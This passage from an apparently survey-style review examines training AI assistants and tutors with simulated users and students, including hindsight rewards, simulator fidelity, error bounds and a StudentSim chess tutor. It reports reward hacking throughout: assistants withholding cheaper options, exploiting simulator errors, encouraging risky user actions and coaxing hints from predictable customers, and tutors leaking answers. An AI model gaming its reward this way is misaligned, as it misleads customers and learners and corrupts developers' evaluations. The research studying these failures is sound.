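The main study used assistant replies written in advance and only ten scenarios, so its result is less certain to hold for other products than for other people. The participants were shopping to meet someone else's requirement, with no money at stake. Most importantly, they learned the true facts about the product, whereas training had used simulated outcomes. The study therefore shows that training with simulated hindsight can produce better advice in a setting where outcomes are easy to simulate accurately.

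### What a delayed verdict leaves open

A delayed rating stops the assistant from earning reward by promising something the purchase won't deliver, but it doesn't penalize the assistant for hiding a better option. In another example from Liang and colleagues, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The assistant trained with partial hindsight said that only the $950 model had them, although a $770 model did too. The customer bought the expensive one, found that it met the requirement, and had no reason to complain. Oracle hindsight would have revealed the cheaper model, but real customers rarely get that information.

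The assistant can also gain reward from an error in the outcome model that its words did not cause. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70% of new laptops and 60% of refurbished ones satisfy their buyers, but the outcome model predicts 80% for the refurbished ones. The assistant's advice determines which laptop the customer buys, so training favors recommending refurbished ones. As in the hint example, the problem arises because the error differs between the options.

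This went badly in the action-advice setting. The simulated user did something risky, reported how it went, and then rated the assistant's next reply, so part of the reward came after an outcome. But Williams and colleagues had made the harmful action feel good, which they acknowledge is unrealistic, so encouraging the user led to higher ratings later. A pleasant first experience of gambling is a real outcome, but the outcome that matters comes later.

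### From product features to understanding

Delaying the verdict works well in the shop partly because the chat can't change the product. Nothing the assistant says affects whether the television has 8K resolution, so once the customer has chosen, the outcome model doesn't need the chat as input. Similarly, a simulated customer who arrives at the airport without a ticket would probably stop rewarding a booking assistant for false confirmations.

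In the theoretical argument, the customer's state of mind after the chat should affect the outcome only through what the customer does next. Tutoring is different because the conversation itself changes the student's understanding, which is much of the outcome. An outcome model for tutoring therefore has to take the lesson into account, and this lets the tutor influence the model's prediction. A tutor that gets the student to say "now I understand" might raise the predicted test score without teaching anything.

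Testing the simulated student avoids relying on such statements. EDUARDO also hides the tutor's words and sets a new problem. The student's answer is then right or wrong, as with the television. But whether this student should be able to solve the problem still depends on how the simulator models learning and forgetting. If the simulated student forgets at the same rate after a hint as after a worked answer, delaying the test by a simulated day would still reward the wrong reply in the hint example.

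Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query to an outcome model may not capture long, complicated chains of cause and effect. None of their experiments measured learning. Even when the assistant recommended online courses, the outcome was whether the course had the features the student required, such as a certificate or a mentor.

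## One assistant, several simulators: what carries over to people

Results from different projects are weak evidence about which kind of simulator trains the better assistant, because the projects also differ in their models, rewards and tests. Suh and colleagues changed only the simulator. In tests with people, the assistant trained with the most common kind of prompted simulator did no better than the model it started from, while the one trained with a fine-tuned simulator did moderately better.

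### Four simulators for the same assistant

The starting assistant was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model. All four simulators used a larger model from the same family, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct:

- Basic prompt: the model plays the user from the first message on, following CollabLLM's instructions for its simulated user.
- Real opening: a real user's message opens the conversation, and the model continues it with the same instructions.
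- Personas: the conversation also opens with a real message, but the instructions vary at random. Some describe an impatient user, for example, and others a careless typist or someone who asks side questions.
- Fine-tuned: after the real opening, a version of the model trained on users' messages takes over. The messages came from about 269,000 English conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chats with OpenAI's models.

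Each simulator received a short summary of what the original user wanted, which the assistant couldn't see. The simulator and the assistant then talked for up to five exchanges. Two LLM judges read the conversation and the summary and scored the assistant's helpfulness from 0 to 10. The average of their scores was the reward. Training used GRPO with five rollouts per task, and each run took roughly 100,000 simulated conversations.

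The reward includes no later test or outcome, so a reply's later benefit counts only if it makes the rest of the conversation look more helpful to the judges.

### Results on real users' requests

WildBench is a test built from 1,024 WildChat conversations that were not in the training data. The assistant sees a real conversation and writes only the last reply. Three LLM judges that had no part in training check the reply against a list of about 11 requirements. An assistant wins a comparison if its reply meets more requirements than the other assistant's, and a tie counts as half a win.

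| Simulator used in training | Requirements met (%) | Wins against starting model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 51.1 | – |
| Basic prompt | 53.6 | 55.4 |
| Real opening | 56.6 | 59.9 |
| Personas | 57.7 | 61.3 |
| Fine-tuned | 61.5 | 68.4 |

The win rates have 95% margins of error of about 2.7 points. These margins don't account for variation between training runs, because each assistant was trained only once, but the ranking was the same when training started from a smaller model with 1.5 billion parameters.

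Real opening messages alone closed more than a third of the gap between the basic prompt and the fine-tuned simulator. The later turns mattered too, since the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 60.0% of comparisons against the one trained with real openings and prompted follow-ups.

The fine-tuned simulator's advantage over the basic prompt was largest in creative writing (12.9 points), role-play (11.8) and editing (10.2). There was no clear difference in math or coding. Suh and colleagues suggest that success on those tasks depends mostly on the assistant's ability to solve the problem, which simulated conversations did little to improve.

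They also trained an assistant without any simulator. It wrote single replies to real, recorded conversations, and the same judges scored each reply on its own. This assistant met 61.0% of the requirements and effectively tied with the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator, winning 49.3% of comparisons. It won 57% to 63% of comparisons against each of the three assistants trained with prompted simulators.

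WildBench favors this simpler method because the test also scores a single reply to a recorded conversation, so it can't give credit for a question whose benefit comes later. Still, given the tie, these results provide no evidence that looking ahead helps. They do suggest that training with a prompted simulator can be worse than using no simulator.

### Larger simulators

To test whether a more capable model plays a user better, Suh and colleagues ran the persona version on two newer models, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. The resulting assistants met 57.5% and 59.2% of the requirements, compared with 57.7% for the original. The researchers conclude that scaling up a prompted simulator doesn't help. But the assistant trained with Qwen3-32B won 53.3% of comparisons with the one trained with Qwen3-14B, with a margin of error of 2.7 points, so scaling may help slightly.

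Fine-tuned simulators gained more from size than prompted ones did. With 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, they produced assistants that met 60.7%, 61.5% and 64.8% of the requirements. The gain from 7 to 14 billion could easily be chance, but the gain from 14 to 32 billion is clear. Larger fine-tuned simulators also predicted unseen users' words more accurately. Suh and colleagues think a stronger prompted model mainly writes more fluently, which doesn't make it more like a user.

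### Changing the simulator at test time

In a cross-simulator test, each assistant talks to simulated users it wasn't trained with. Suh and colleagues paired every assistant with every simulator. They also added a second fine-tuned simulator, trained on later WildChat conversations, mostly with newer OpenAI models. The table gives the judges' average scores, converted to a 0–100 scale. Each column is an assistant, named after the simulator used to train it.

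| Simulator in the test | Starting model | Basic prompt | Real opening | Personas | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Real opening | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Second fine-tuned | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

Only scores in the same row are comparable, because cooperative simulated users make any assistant look better.

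A developer who tested the two assistants only with the basic prompt as the user would see scores of 88.5 and 88.7 and conclude that the basic prompt trains assistants as well as the fine-tuned simulator does. But with either fine-tuned simulator as the user, the same assistants score almost 10 points apart. The travel-booking experiments of 2005 had the same problem.

The assistant trained with real openings fell further behind in longer conversations when the fine-tuned simulator played the user, but the gap stayed about the same when a prompted simulator did.

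### 283 people choosing between replies

Suh and colleagues then recruited 283 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person wrote a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement on a topic picked from a list. At every turn, two unnamed assistants replied side by side. The participant chose the better reply and explained why, and the conversation continued from that reply for at least five turns. At least 90 people judged each pair of assistants.

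| Comparison | Wins for the first assistant (%) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt against starting model | 50.6 | 46.5 to 54.9 |
| Fine-tuned against starting model | 58.1 | 54.3 to 61.8 |
| Fine-tuned against basic prompt | 57.3 | 53.4 to 61.1 |

People picked the trained assistant 58.1% of the time, a real but modest improvement over an even split. The first interval is also consistent with a small benefit or a small harm from training with the basic prompt.

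Participants often described the replies of the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator as personal and natural, though some found them too long. They liked the thoroughness of the assistant trained with the basic prompt but said it was stiff and used too many bullet points.

The study can't show how much of the difference came from realistic follow-up messages, because the fine-tuned simulator also started from real opening messages, which the basic prompt lacked, and the study didn't include the two intermediate simulators. The WildBench gap was large for writing in particular, so people might notice less difference on other tasks.

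The study measured which replies participants preferred in writing tasks, not whether those replies helped them later. Participants judged each reply as soon as they had read it, much as annotators do in RLHF, so a question that would improve the draft two turns later could win only if the participant already valued it. The conversation also mixed replies from both assistants, so its outcome could not be attributed to either one. The study did not measure whether the finished text was better or whether people could write the next one with less help.

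The human results also show a weakness in the cross-simulator test. With either fine-tuned simulator as the user, training with the basic prompt seemed to improve the assistant by 12 points, but people hardly preferred it to the starting model. One likely reason is that the test changed the simulator but kept the judges used in training, so it could expose errors in the simulated user's reactions but not in the judges' verdicts. On WildBench, where different judges scored the replies, the share of requirements the same assistant met rose by only 2.5 points.

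### How errors add up over a conversation

*From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* explains mathematically why a small error in each simulated message can matter. The argument uses total variation, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, from 0 when they are identical to 1 when they don't overlap.

Suppose that, at every point in a conversation, the simulator's probabilities for the next message are within ε of a real user's in total variation. One can then match simulated conversations with real ones so that, at each turn, at most a share ε of the pairs that still agree diverge. After H turns, at most H × ε of the pairs have diverged. If the only reward comes at the end and lies between 0 and 1, it can differ by at most 1 in those pairs and not at all in the rest. Therefore

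|average reward with people − average reward with simulator| ≤ H × ε

With five turns and ε = 0.04, the limit is 0.2. A policy that scores 0.60 with the simulator could score anywhere from 0.40 to 0.80 with people. The estimates for two policies can each be off by 0.2, so a lead of 0.3 in simulation doesn't guarantee that the leading policy is better with people.

The paper's own version covers rewards at every turn. An early error also affects every later reward, so the limit on the total error grows with the square of the number of turns.

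These are worst cases, in which every divergence turns complete success into complete failure or the reverse. But many differences are harmless. A simulated user who always writes "Yes, please" where real users write "yes" has an ε close to 1 at that turn, yet the conversation may end the same way. The formula therefore helps explain why long rollouts are risky, but is less useful for calculating the error of an actual simulator.

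ε also depends on the policy. Suppose a developer measures an ε of 0.04 on conversations with an existing assistant. During training, the new assistant starts asking three questions in one message, which the old one rarely did. The simulator answers all three, but real users answer only the first. If ε rises to 0.10, the limit for five turns rises from 0.2 to 0.5, and the developer can't detect this from the original measurement.

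Training makes this more likely because it moves the policy toward whatever earns reward, including conversations where the simulator's errors raise the reward. Suh and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuned simulators also have this weakness, since they learned from conversations with particular assistants.

They attribute the prompted simulators' poor results to a narrower version of the same problem. A prompted simulator is so predictable that the assistant practices only a small range of conversations. Real users rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get frustrated, and an assistant trained this way doesn't encounter this behavior until after training.

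### A predictable simulated customer

Zeng, Lu and colleagues (*LOGIGEN*, 2026) tested directly whether predictability leads agents to exploit the simulator. They trained customer-service agents with the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 playing the customer. The reward depended on how close the agent brought a database to the required final state, with a penalty for breaking company rules, so the agent couldn't earn reward just by sounding helpful.

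The researchers varied the simulator's temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a language model picks its words. At 0.1, the simulated customer nearly always used the most probable wording. At 1.0, it chose words according to the model's probabilities, so its messages varied more.

The agent trained with the predictable customer earned reward faster and reached a higher reward level. But it got worse on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, while the agent trained with the more random customer held up. Zeng and colleagues suggest that an agent can learn phrases that make a predictable customer give extra hints or more convenient answers.

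The reward came from the database, so a mistaken judge can't explain this result. The result is good evidence that an agent can exploit a simulator's reactions even when the verdict is accurate. But the benchmark also uses a simulated customer, so the experiment doesn't show how either agent would do with people.

Randomness helps only partly, because it produces more of the messages the model might plausibly write but doesn't add behavior the model hardly ever shows, such as leaving the conversation. Suh and colleagues ran all their simulators at a temperature of 0.7, and the assistants trained with the prompted ones were still weaker.

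### Why CollabLLM's users were more satisfied

CollabLLM used a prompted simulator too, and people rated its documents more highly than the original model's. Suh and colleagues' basic simulator even had the same instructions, and their judges used one of CollabLLM's scoring guides. But much else was different:

| | CollabLLM | Suh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Llama, 8 billion parameters | Qwen, 3 billion parameters |
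| Simulator | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen, 14 billion parameters |
| Simulator's goal in writing tasks | A finished article | A short summary |
| Examples from a stronger model | Yes, from GPT-4o | No |
| Reward | Task success, length and engagement | Helpfulness |
| Training tasks | Documents, code and math | General chat |
| Human judgment | Ratings of one assistant during and after the conversation, plus time | Choice between two replies at every turn |

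Some of CollabLLM's gains may come from imitating GPT-4o. CollabLLM had also trained on document writing, the task that participants in its study then did. The study measured time and ratings over a whole conversation, so it could capture the benefit of an early question better than a choice between two replies could.

The two results are therefore compatible. CollabLLM shows that a whole training method built around a prompted simulator can produce an assistant that people like better, though the assistant's lead over an untrained model with a good prompt was small enough to be due to chance. Suh and colleagues show that changing only the simulator makes a difference, but not that every prompted simulator is useless. According to the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), tests with people confirmed the gains of UserRL, which trains agents with simulated users on tasks such as travel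 planning and persuasion.

*From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* tried to reproduce CollabLLM with Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, and got weaker results. The BLEU score for documents rose only from 32.2 to 33.1, and accuracy in math stayed at 82.3%. The reproduction left out CollabLLM's second training stage, so it tests only part of the method.

The size of the fine-tuned simulator's advantage is also uncertain. Naous and colleagues made a similar comparison with a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant, which met 28.8% of WildBench's requirements before training, 39.8% after training with a prompted simulator and 40.6% with a fine-tuned one. Letting their own simulator supply the ratings raised this to 41.4%. Training with the prompted simulator therefore produced most of the improvement. Suh and colleagues had found a gap of about 5 points between the prompted simulator with real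 openings and the fine-tuned one for an assistant of the same size.

One possible reason is that Naous and colleagues' simulators had only 4 billion parameters, and fine-tuned simulators seem to improve with size. Another is that Naous and colleagues rewarded the average rating of the individual replies, while Suh and colleagues scored the whole conversation. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

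### A low fidelity score and a better assistant

The other apparent conflict is with the User-Sim Index from the τ-bench study. Simulators fine-tuned on users' messages scored below most general-purpose models on that index, but the best assistant here was trained with a simulator of that type.

The likely reason is that τ-bench assigns detailed roles, which such simulators struggle to play. Suh and colleagues gave theirs only a short summary of an ordinary chat, so the conversation could still be useful practice if the simulator left out a detail.

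Gul and colleagues measured this weakness in Suh and colleagues' own fine-tuned simulator. It communicated 88% of the required information when the task had one part but 40% when it had seven. It averaged 61%, compared with 80% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But 41% of its conversations could pass for a real user's, about four times GPT-5.6 Sol's share. A simulator like this may be better for training a writing assistant but poor for training an airline agent.

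Suh and colleagues compared their simulators with real users on nine measures and checked whether simulators that matched users more closely produced assistants that scored higher on WildBench. This was broadly true for the meaning of messages, the distribution of their lengths and the decision to end the conversation, but not for average word length or capitalization. A single fidelity score can't capture these differences between measures. Prompted simulators almost never ended a conversation where the real user had, so assistants trained with them got little practice with users who stop early.

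These patterns come from only a handful of simulators, so they can't show which kind of realism caused the improvement. Suh and colleagues recommend judging a simulator by how well an assistant trained with it performs with people. That is slow and expensive, because each new simulator requires another training run and user study.

### Attempts to make training more reliable

*From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* tries calibration, which means fine-tuning the simulator before using it to train an assistant. The simulator was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the assistant was Gemma-3-4B. The assistant's reward came only from its final document or answer.

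| Training | Documents: BLEU | Documents: tokens | Math: correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 | 2,470 | 82.3 |
| Recorded conversations, no simulator | 33.8 | 3,090 | 85.0 |
| Prompted simulator | 26.1 | 4,000 | 89.3 |
| Calibrated simulator | 34.6 | 2,270 | 91.5 |

Training with the prompted simulator made the assistant's documents worse and its conversations much longer. According to the paper, this happened because prompted users accept bad work or give away the answer. Calibrating the simulator reversed the decline in document quality. In math, the calibrated simulator's advantage over the prompted one was smaller than the variation between training runs.

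The method is meant to use real people's conversations, but in these experiments a larger language model played the users. The results therefore show that imitating a better simulator can help, but not that the calibrated simulator resembles people.

*MIMESIS* (2026) trains its simulator on human conversations, then uses reinforcement learning with 13 patterns of realistic behavior. Across eight training environments, agents trained with the 9-billion-parameter version did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user. This held when the agents were tested with nine other simulated users, none of which had been used in training. This test is broader than Suh and colleagues', but it involved no real users, and simulators can share errors.

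Others reward a simulator for being hard to tell from a person. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, had an LLM judge compare each simulated message with what the real user wrote. They also asked 360 people to pick the real message from such pairs. In chats, people picked the simulated message 57% of the time, compared with 49% for a simulator that had only been fine-tuned. A perfect imitation would score 50%, so the higher figure may partly reflect what people expect a human to sound like. Wang and colleagues had already limited the reward for seeming more human than the real user, because early versions of the simulator exploited it.

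Gul and colleagues ran into the same problem. They trained UserLM-2.0 to fool a discriminator, a small model that classifies conversations as real or simulated. When they kept the discriminator fixed, the simulator learned to fool it within 75 training steps by writing longer messages in fewer turns. In the final tests, 11% of its conversations passed for real, compared with 72% when they retrained the discriminator every 25 steps.

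An assistant in training may similarly need a simulator that keeps changing. Suh and colleagues propose releasing the improved assistant to some real users, recording their reactions, and updating the simulator before training continues. This would provide data on how people react to the assistant's new kinds of replies, but it would also bring back the expense of human data, which simulation was supposed to avoid. MIMESIS and the calibrated simulator both stayed fixed while the assistants trained.

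Another proposal, which takes less computation, is to start each rollout partway through a real conversation and simulate only a few turns. With ε = 0.04, the error in the final reward is at most 0.08 for two simulated turns, compared with 0.2 for five. But short rollouts can miss later benefits, as with CollabLLM. Suh and colleagues suggest adjusting rollout length during training, which would require knowing where the simulator can still be trusted.

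## StudentSim: a simulator fitted to real learners as a tutor's reward

Suh and colleagues trained their best simulator on messages from many users. *StudentSim*, by Ke Yang and colleagues at Microsoft Research and the University of Illinois, instead fits a separate simulated student to each of 60 real learners. The researchers also used a simulator of this kind to train a chess tutor, which chess players rated above a tutor trained with GPT-5.4 as the student. But the simulator may not be the reason for the higher rating, because the reward also directly scored the tutor on two of the three qualities that the players rated.

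### From pooled records to one student

Few students leave enough records to train a language model on. In the collection of English learners' essays that Yang and colleagues used, the median learner had written three. They therefore trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in two stages, first on the pooled records of many students in one subject and then on a single student's records. Each student gets an adapter, a small set of weights added to the shared model.

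| Subject | Students pooled | Pooled records | Students simulated individually | Records for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 100 | 100,000 | 30 | 1,000 |
| English writing | 200 | 7,800 | 15 | 73 |
| Mathematics | 200 | 23,400 | 15 | 153 |

The chess moves come from Lichess, a free website where people play each other. The mathematics answers come from *FoundationalASSIST* (2026), a collection from the American practice platform ASSISTments. It records what each student wrote, while earlier ASSISTments collections recorded only whether the answer was right. When asked how many batches of spice mix nine cups of chili powder would make at three-quarters of a cup each, one student wrote 27 instead of 12. A simulator can learn to make that mistake only from records that include it.

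Most training examples contain just a problem and the student's own response. About a fifth also contain guidance on a mistake, followed by a corrected response. For the English essays, the researchers produced this guidance by putting real teachers' corrections into fixed templates. In chess, GPT-4o or GPT-5.1 wrote it from an engine's analysis of the position. In mathematics, GPT-5.4 wrote it from the answer key.

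The corrected response was always the engine's best move, the right answer or the teacher's correction, never what the student did next. So although StudentSim learned mistakes from real students, it learned how students react to teaching from examples in which guidance always works.

Pooling clearly helped in chess, where replacing the pooled records with one player's 1,000 records repeated 100 times lowered the share of moves predicted correctly from 51% to 46%, averaged over three players. The researchers don't report a comparison between the pooled simulator and the individual ones, so the value of the second stage is unknown. In mathematics, that stage was only three updates to the weights. The prompt also describes each student's past results and habits, so even the pooled simulator could behave differently for each student.

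The tests also did not include students with very few records. The 15 English learners were among the most active in the collection and had written about 92 essays each.

### Two scores for a simulated student

Behavioral fidelity measures how closely the simulator's response to a new problem matches the student's own. The simulator is trained on each student's earlier records and tested on later ones. In chess, the score is the share of positions in which the simulator picks the player's actual move. In mathematics, it is the share of problems in which the simulator picks the student's answer over three common answers from other students. For essays, the score compares how many errors of seven kinds an automatic checker finds per 100 words in the simulator's writing and in the student's.

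Guidance responsiveness is the share of recorded mistakes that the simulator corrects after reading the guidance. The baseline for chess is Maia2, a model that predicts the moves of human players at a given rating. For the other subjects, the baseline is Qwen3-4B without this training.

| Subject and score | Baseline | GPT-5.4 | StudentSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess: fidelity | 0.454 | 0.232 | 0.515 |
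| Chess: responsiveness | 0.272 | 0.719 | 0.907 |
| English: fidelity | 0.513 | 0.514 | 0.562 |
| English: responsiveness | 0.020 | 0.595 | 0.642 |
| Mathematics: fidelity | 0.492 | 0.612 | 0.638 |
| Mathematics: responsiveness | 0.613 | 0.710 | 0.918 |

### How well it reproduces a particular student

In one test position, one player pushed a pawn two squares into the center, another pushed the same pawn one square, and a third used a bishop to pin a knight. Maia2, which receives only the position and the players' ratings, predicted the two-square push for all three. GPT-5.4, which received a description of each player's recent games, got all three wrong, while StudentSim got all three right. The researchers chose this position as an illustration. At its average success rate, StudentSim would correctly predict three independent moves in a row about one time in seven.

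The comparison with GPT-5.4 in chess isn't quite fair. StudentSim's prompt lists the five moves that Maia2 considers most likely, with their probabilities, but GPT-5.4's prompt didn't include this list. Copying the top move from the list would have scored about 0.45, nearly twice GPT-5.4's score. StudentSim's gain of six percentage points over Maia2 is more informative.

Others had already fitted chess models to individuals. The personalized models in *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (2020) predicted moves 4–5% more accurately than the best model for a player's rating. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) reports that such gains took about 5,000 games per player, while its method needed only 20 games to raise accuracy from 51.5% to 53.2%.

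StudentSim's larger gain may come partly from openings, which many players repeat from game to game. Its fidelity test includes openings, whereas Tang and colleagues left out each side's first five moves. They also note that a player won't always choose the same move in the same position, so the highest achievable score is far below 100%.

Predicting exact moves also differs from capturing how someone plays. In *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026) fitted the same Maia model to 16 leading players of the past. Its accuracy rose only from 45.0% to 45.5%, but its overall mix of moves came closer to each player's, with their measure of distance falling from 0.159 to 0.141. Letting the model search ahead cut accuracy to 26.3% but reduced the distance to 0.101, although they warn that part of this may be a side effect of the method. For training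 a tutor, a realistic mix of mistakes probably matters more than the exact move in each position.

The mathematics score can favor a simulator that makes no mistakes. Students had answered 70.6% of the test problems correctly, so a simulator that always picked the right answer would score 0.706, higher than StudentSim's 0.638. StudentSim's lead over GPT-5.4 is also small enough to be due to chance, since it was measured on 990 answers.

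The essay score is lenient in another way. Half of it is the similarity in total error rate, and the other half is the average similarity across the seven kinds of error. If neither essay contains a certain kind of error, that kind counts as a perfect match. Suppose a learner makes six spelling errors per 100 words and no other errors. A flawless simulated essay gets 0 for the total and 0 for spelling, but 1 for each of the other six kinds, so its fidelity is

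½ × 0 + ½ × 6/7 = 0.43

StudentSim's 0.562 is therefore less impressive than it looks, though it is still better than GPT-5.4's 0.514.

### How easily it learns

The chess guidance came in four styles, which differ in how much of the answer they reveal. In one endgame, a player turned a winning position into a losing one by pushing a pawn at the side of the board instead of bringing the king over to stop an enemy pawn. A direct correction names the right king move and explains it. A comparison compares that move with others, and strategic advice explains the right plan for the position. A Socratic message only asks questions, such as what role the king could play.

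StudentSim found the engine's move after 99.6% of direct corrections and 76.5% of Socratic messages. GPT-5.4 found it after 96.5% and 51.7%, but the researchers had told it to reply with only a move and no reasoning. In one Socratic message, the tutor asked about a queen move that gives check from the queenside but didn't name the square. StudentSim found the move, while GPT-5.4 moved the queen to the wrong square.

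Following a hint like this requires some understanding of the tutor's text. StudentSim found the engine's best move 17% of the time when trained without guidance examples, and 83% of the time when 2.5% of its training examples included guidance. A small language model could hardly find that move so often by itself, so most of the improvement in chess must come from using the guidance.

In mathematics, StudentSim may be able to solve the problem without help. Do and colleagues require a simulated student to keep its mistake when feedback is irrelevant. In their arithmetic test, a model of the same family and size as StudentSim's base corrected itself after 94% of relevant messages, 93% of irrelevant ones and 92% of messages that said only that the answer was wrong. Yang and colleagues report no tests with irrelevant feedback or a bare request to try again. If StudentSim also corrects most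 of its mathematics mistakes after such messages, its score of 0.918 is weak evidence about teaching.

A simulated student who corrected every mistake after any message at all would get a perfect score and yet give GRPO no training signal.

Real students are probably harder to teach than StudentSim's simulated ones. StudentSim's mathematics students corrected 92% of their mistakes after one message, and 88% when the message only asked guiding questions. In the Eedi trial, real pupils got 65% of second attempts right after a written hint, though on different problems.

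Yang and colleagues defend their score by appealing to dynamic assessment, in which an examiner helps a learner and then measures what the learner can do with that help. But dynamic assessment is useful because learners differ in how much they gain from the same help. If a higher score always means a better simulator, a simulator that accurately represents a student who gains little would be rated a poor simulator.

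The alternative is to compare the simulator's answer with what the real student did after the same guidance. Yang and colleagues say that collecting real students' answers for every kind of guidance would cost too much, and they leave this comparison to controlled studies with real students. Scarlatos and colleagues made the comparison with recorded tutoring chats, and even their fine-tuned simulators rarely made the same error as the student.

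Developers can also adjust how responsive the simulator is. Giving Socratic examples four times the weight in training raised the score on Socratic messages from 0.61 to 0.67, and Yang and colleagues suggest that the same method could produce a student who tends to ignore Socratic questions. Without data on how real students react, though, developers would have to guess the right setting.

Another reason to distrust the mathematics figure is that the same trained simulator scored 0.565 in one run and 0.952 in another on a sample of 315 records. Yang and colleagues attribute the gap to tiny rounding differences that change close decisions, and they report that the score is stable on the full set of 879 records. But random changes should largely cancel out, and the simulator got about 120 more answers right in the second run, which suggests that something systematic had changed.

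### Training a chess tutor

The tutor was an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model that can read images, and the researchers had already trained it on examples of chess guidance. Each training episode had four steps:

1. The tutor received a position and a bad move that a real player had made there.
2. The tutor wrote guidance.
3. The simulated student read the guidance and chose a new move.
4. The chess engine Stockfish measured how much better the new move was.

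Stockfish's evaluations are in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. If the position is worth q_old after the recorded move and q_new after the revised one, the score for the move is

m = tanh((q_new − q_old) / 500)

The researchers cap the difference at 1,500 centipawns in either direction. The function tanh then keeps the score between −1 and 1, so one very large improvement can't outweigh many ordinary ones. In the endgame above, the pawn push took the evaluation from +425 to −656. If the simulated player instead plays the king move and keeps the evaluation at about +425, the improvement is 1,081 centipawns and the score is 0.97. Repeating the mistake scores 0, and an illegal move scores −1.

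The researchers compared three tutors. One had no reinforcement learning. The other two started from the same model and were trained with GRPO for 20 steps, one with GPT-5.4 playing the student and the other with StudentSim's pooled chess simulator. The individually fitted simulators were not used to train the tutor.

Eight competitive chess players then rated the tutors' replies without knowing which tutor wrote them. Their 74 annotations covered 30 positions, and each annotation rated all three tutors. Accuracy is the share of replies with no seriously misleading factual error. The other two ratings run from 1 to 5, and the players judged personalization for a student who prefers Socratic questions.

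| Tutor | Accuracy (%) | Quality of guidance | Personalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 75.7 | 2.99 | 2.80 |
| Trained with GPT-5.4 as student | 71.6 | 3.08 | 2.42 |
| Trained with StudentSim | 90.5 | 3.31 | 3.93 |

Players found no serious error in the StudentSim tutor's reply in 67 of the 74 annotations, compared with 56 for the tutor without reinforcement learning and 53 for the GPT-5.4 tutor. If the annotations were independent, the 15-percentage-point lead over the tutor without reinforcement learning would have a standard error of about six points. The real uncertainty is larger because several players often rated the same reply. The lead is probably real, but the difference of three annotations between the other two tutors could easily be chance.

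The three strongest players, all rated 2000 or above, gave the same order for accuracy, with 93.3% for the StudentSim tutor, 70.0% for the one without reinforcement learning and 56.7% for the GPT-5.4 tutor. On quality of guidance, they scored the StudentSim tutor only 0.14 points higher than the one without reinforcement learning.

### The simulator or the extra rewards

The StudentSim tutor's reward had two more parts, which the GPT-5.4 tutor's reward lacked. One detector estimated whether the guidance was Socratic, and another looked for six kinds of false statement about the board, such as naming a piece that isn't there. The full reward was

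r = m × e^(−2(1 − p)) × e^(−3b)

Here p is the estimated probability that the guidance is Socratic, and b is a weighted average of the probabilities of the six errors. A reply loses part of its move score unless it is fully Socratic and error-free.

Suppose two replies both lead the simulated player to the right king move, which scores 0.97, and b is 0.1 for both. If p is 0.9 for one and 0.2 for the other, their rewards are 0.59 and 0.15, and the difference comes entirely from style.

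The tutor improved most on the qualities that these extra parts target. Its personalization rating rose by 1.13 points over the tutor without reinforcement learning, and its accuracy by 15 percentage points. Quality of guidance, which neither part rewards directly, rose by only 0.32.

Isolating the simulator's effect would require two more tutors, one trained on StudentSim's move scores alone and one trained with GPT-5.4 as the student plus the same two detectors. The appendices include neither tutor, and although their account of computing time lists comparisons of reward variants, they give no results for them.

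Yang and colleagues argue that the extra parts belong to the simulator. Both detectors are simple classifiers that read StudentSim's internal activity, which isn't possible with a closed model such as GPT-5.4. But a detector doesn't have to read the same model that plays the student. The style detector's training labels came from a word-frequency classifier, and the board detector's came from a program that checks chess rules and from GPT-5.4. The researchers could have applied those tools, or detectors built on another open model, to the guidance of the tutor trained with GPT-5.4.

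If rewarded only for the move score, the tutor would probably have learned to give away the answer. StudentSim's simulated players find the best move more often after a direct correction than after questions, so naming the move gets a higher score. PedagogicalRL's tutor leaked answers for the same reason when there was no penalty. In the chess experiment, the style part of the reward indirectly penalizes leaking, because a direct correction doesn't count as Socratic. The tutor could still name the move inside a question, and the ratings don't show how often it did.

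When guidance makes the student's move worse, the formula also leads training to favor less Socratic replies. If m is −0.5, the more Socratic reply in the example gets −0.30 and the less Socratic one gets −0.07. A false statement about the board likewise reduces the penalty. Such cases were probably rare, because most of the simulator's revised moves are better than the original mistakes.

The experiment therefore shows that this combined reward can produce a tutor whose replies experienced players prefer, but it doesn't show that fitting the simulator to real learners caused that preference.

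### After the revised move

The reward covers one new move in the same position, chosen right after the guidance and with the guidance still in view. It doesn't measure retention, such as whether the player would find the king move a week later, or transfer, such as whether the player would use the king well in a different endgame.

Eight experienced players judged the three tutors' text, but the study did not test whether students learned chess from it. Advice that experienced players find clear may not help a beginner. Yang and colleagues leave measuring real students' learning to a later deployment study.

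The existing records can't fill this gap, because Lichess games show whether a player improves over time but not what guidance the player received or would have benefited from. Researchers could run a direct test by giving real players guidance from a randomly chosen tutor after a mistake, then having them play similar positions a week later without help. Stockfish could score the later moves as it scored the simulated ones.

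## Trials with real students: teaching policies judged by later tests

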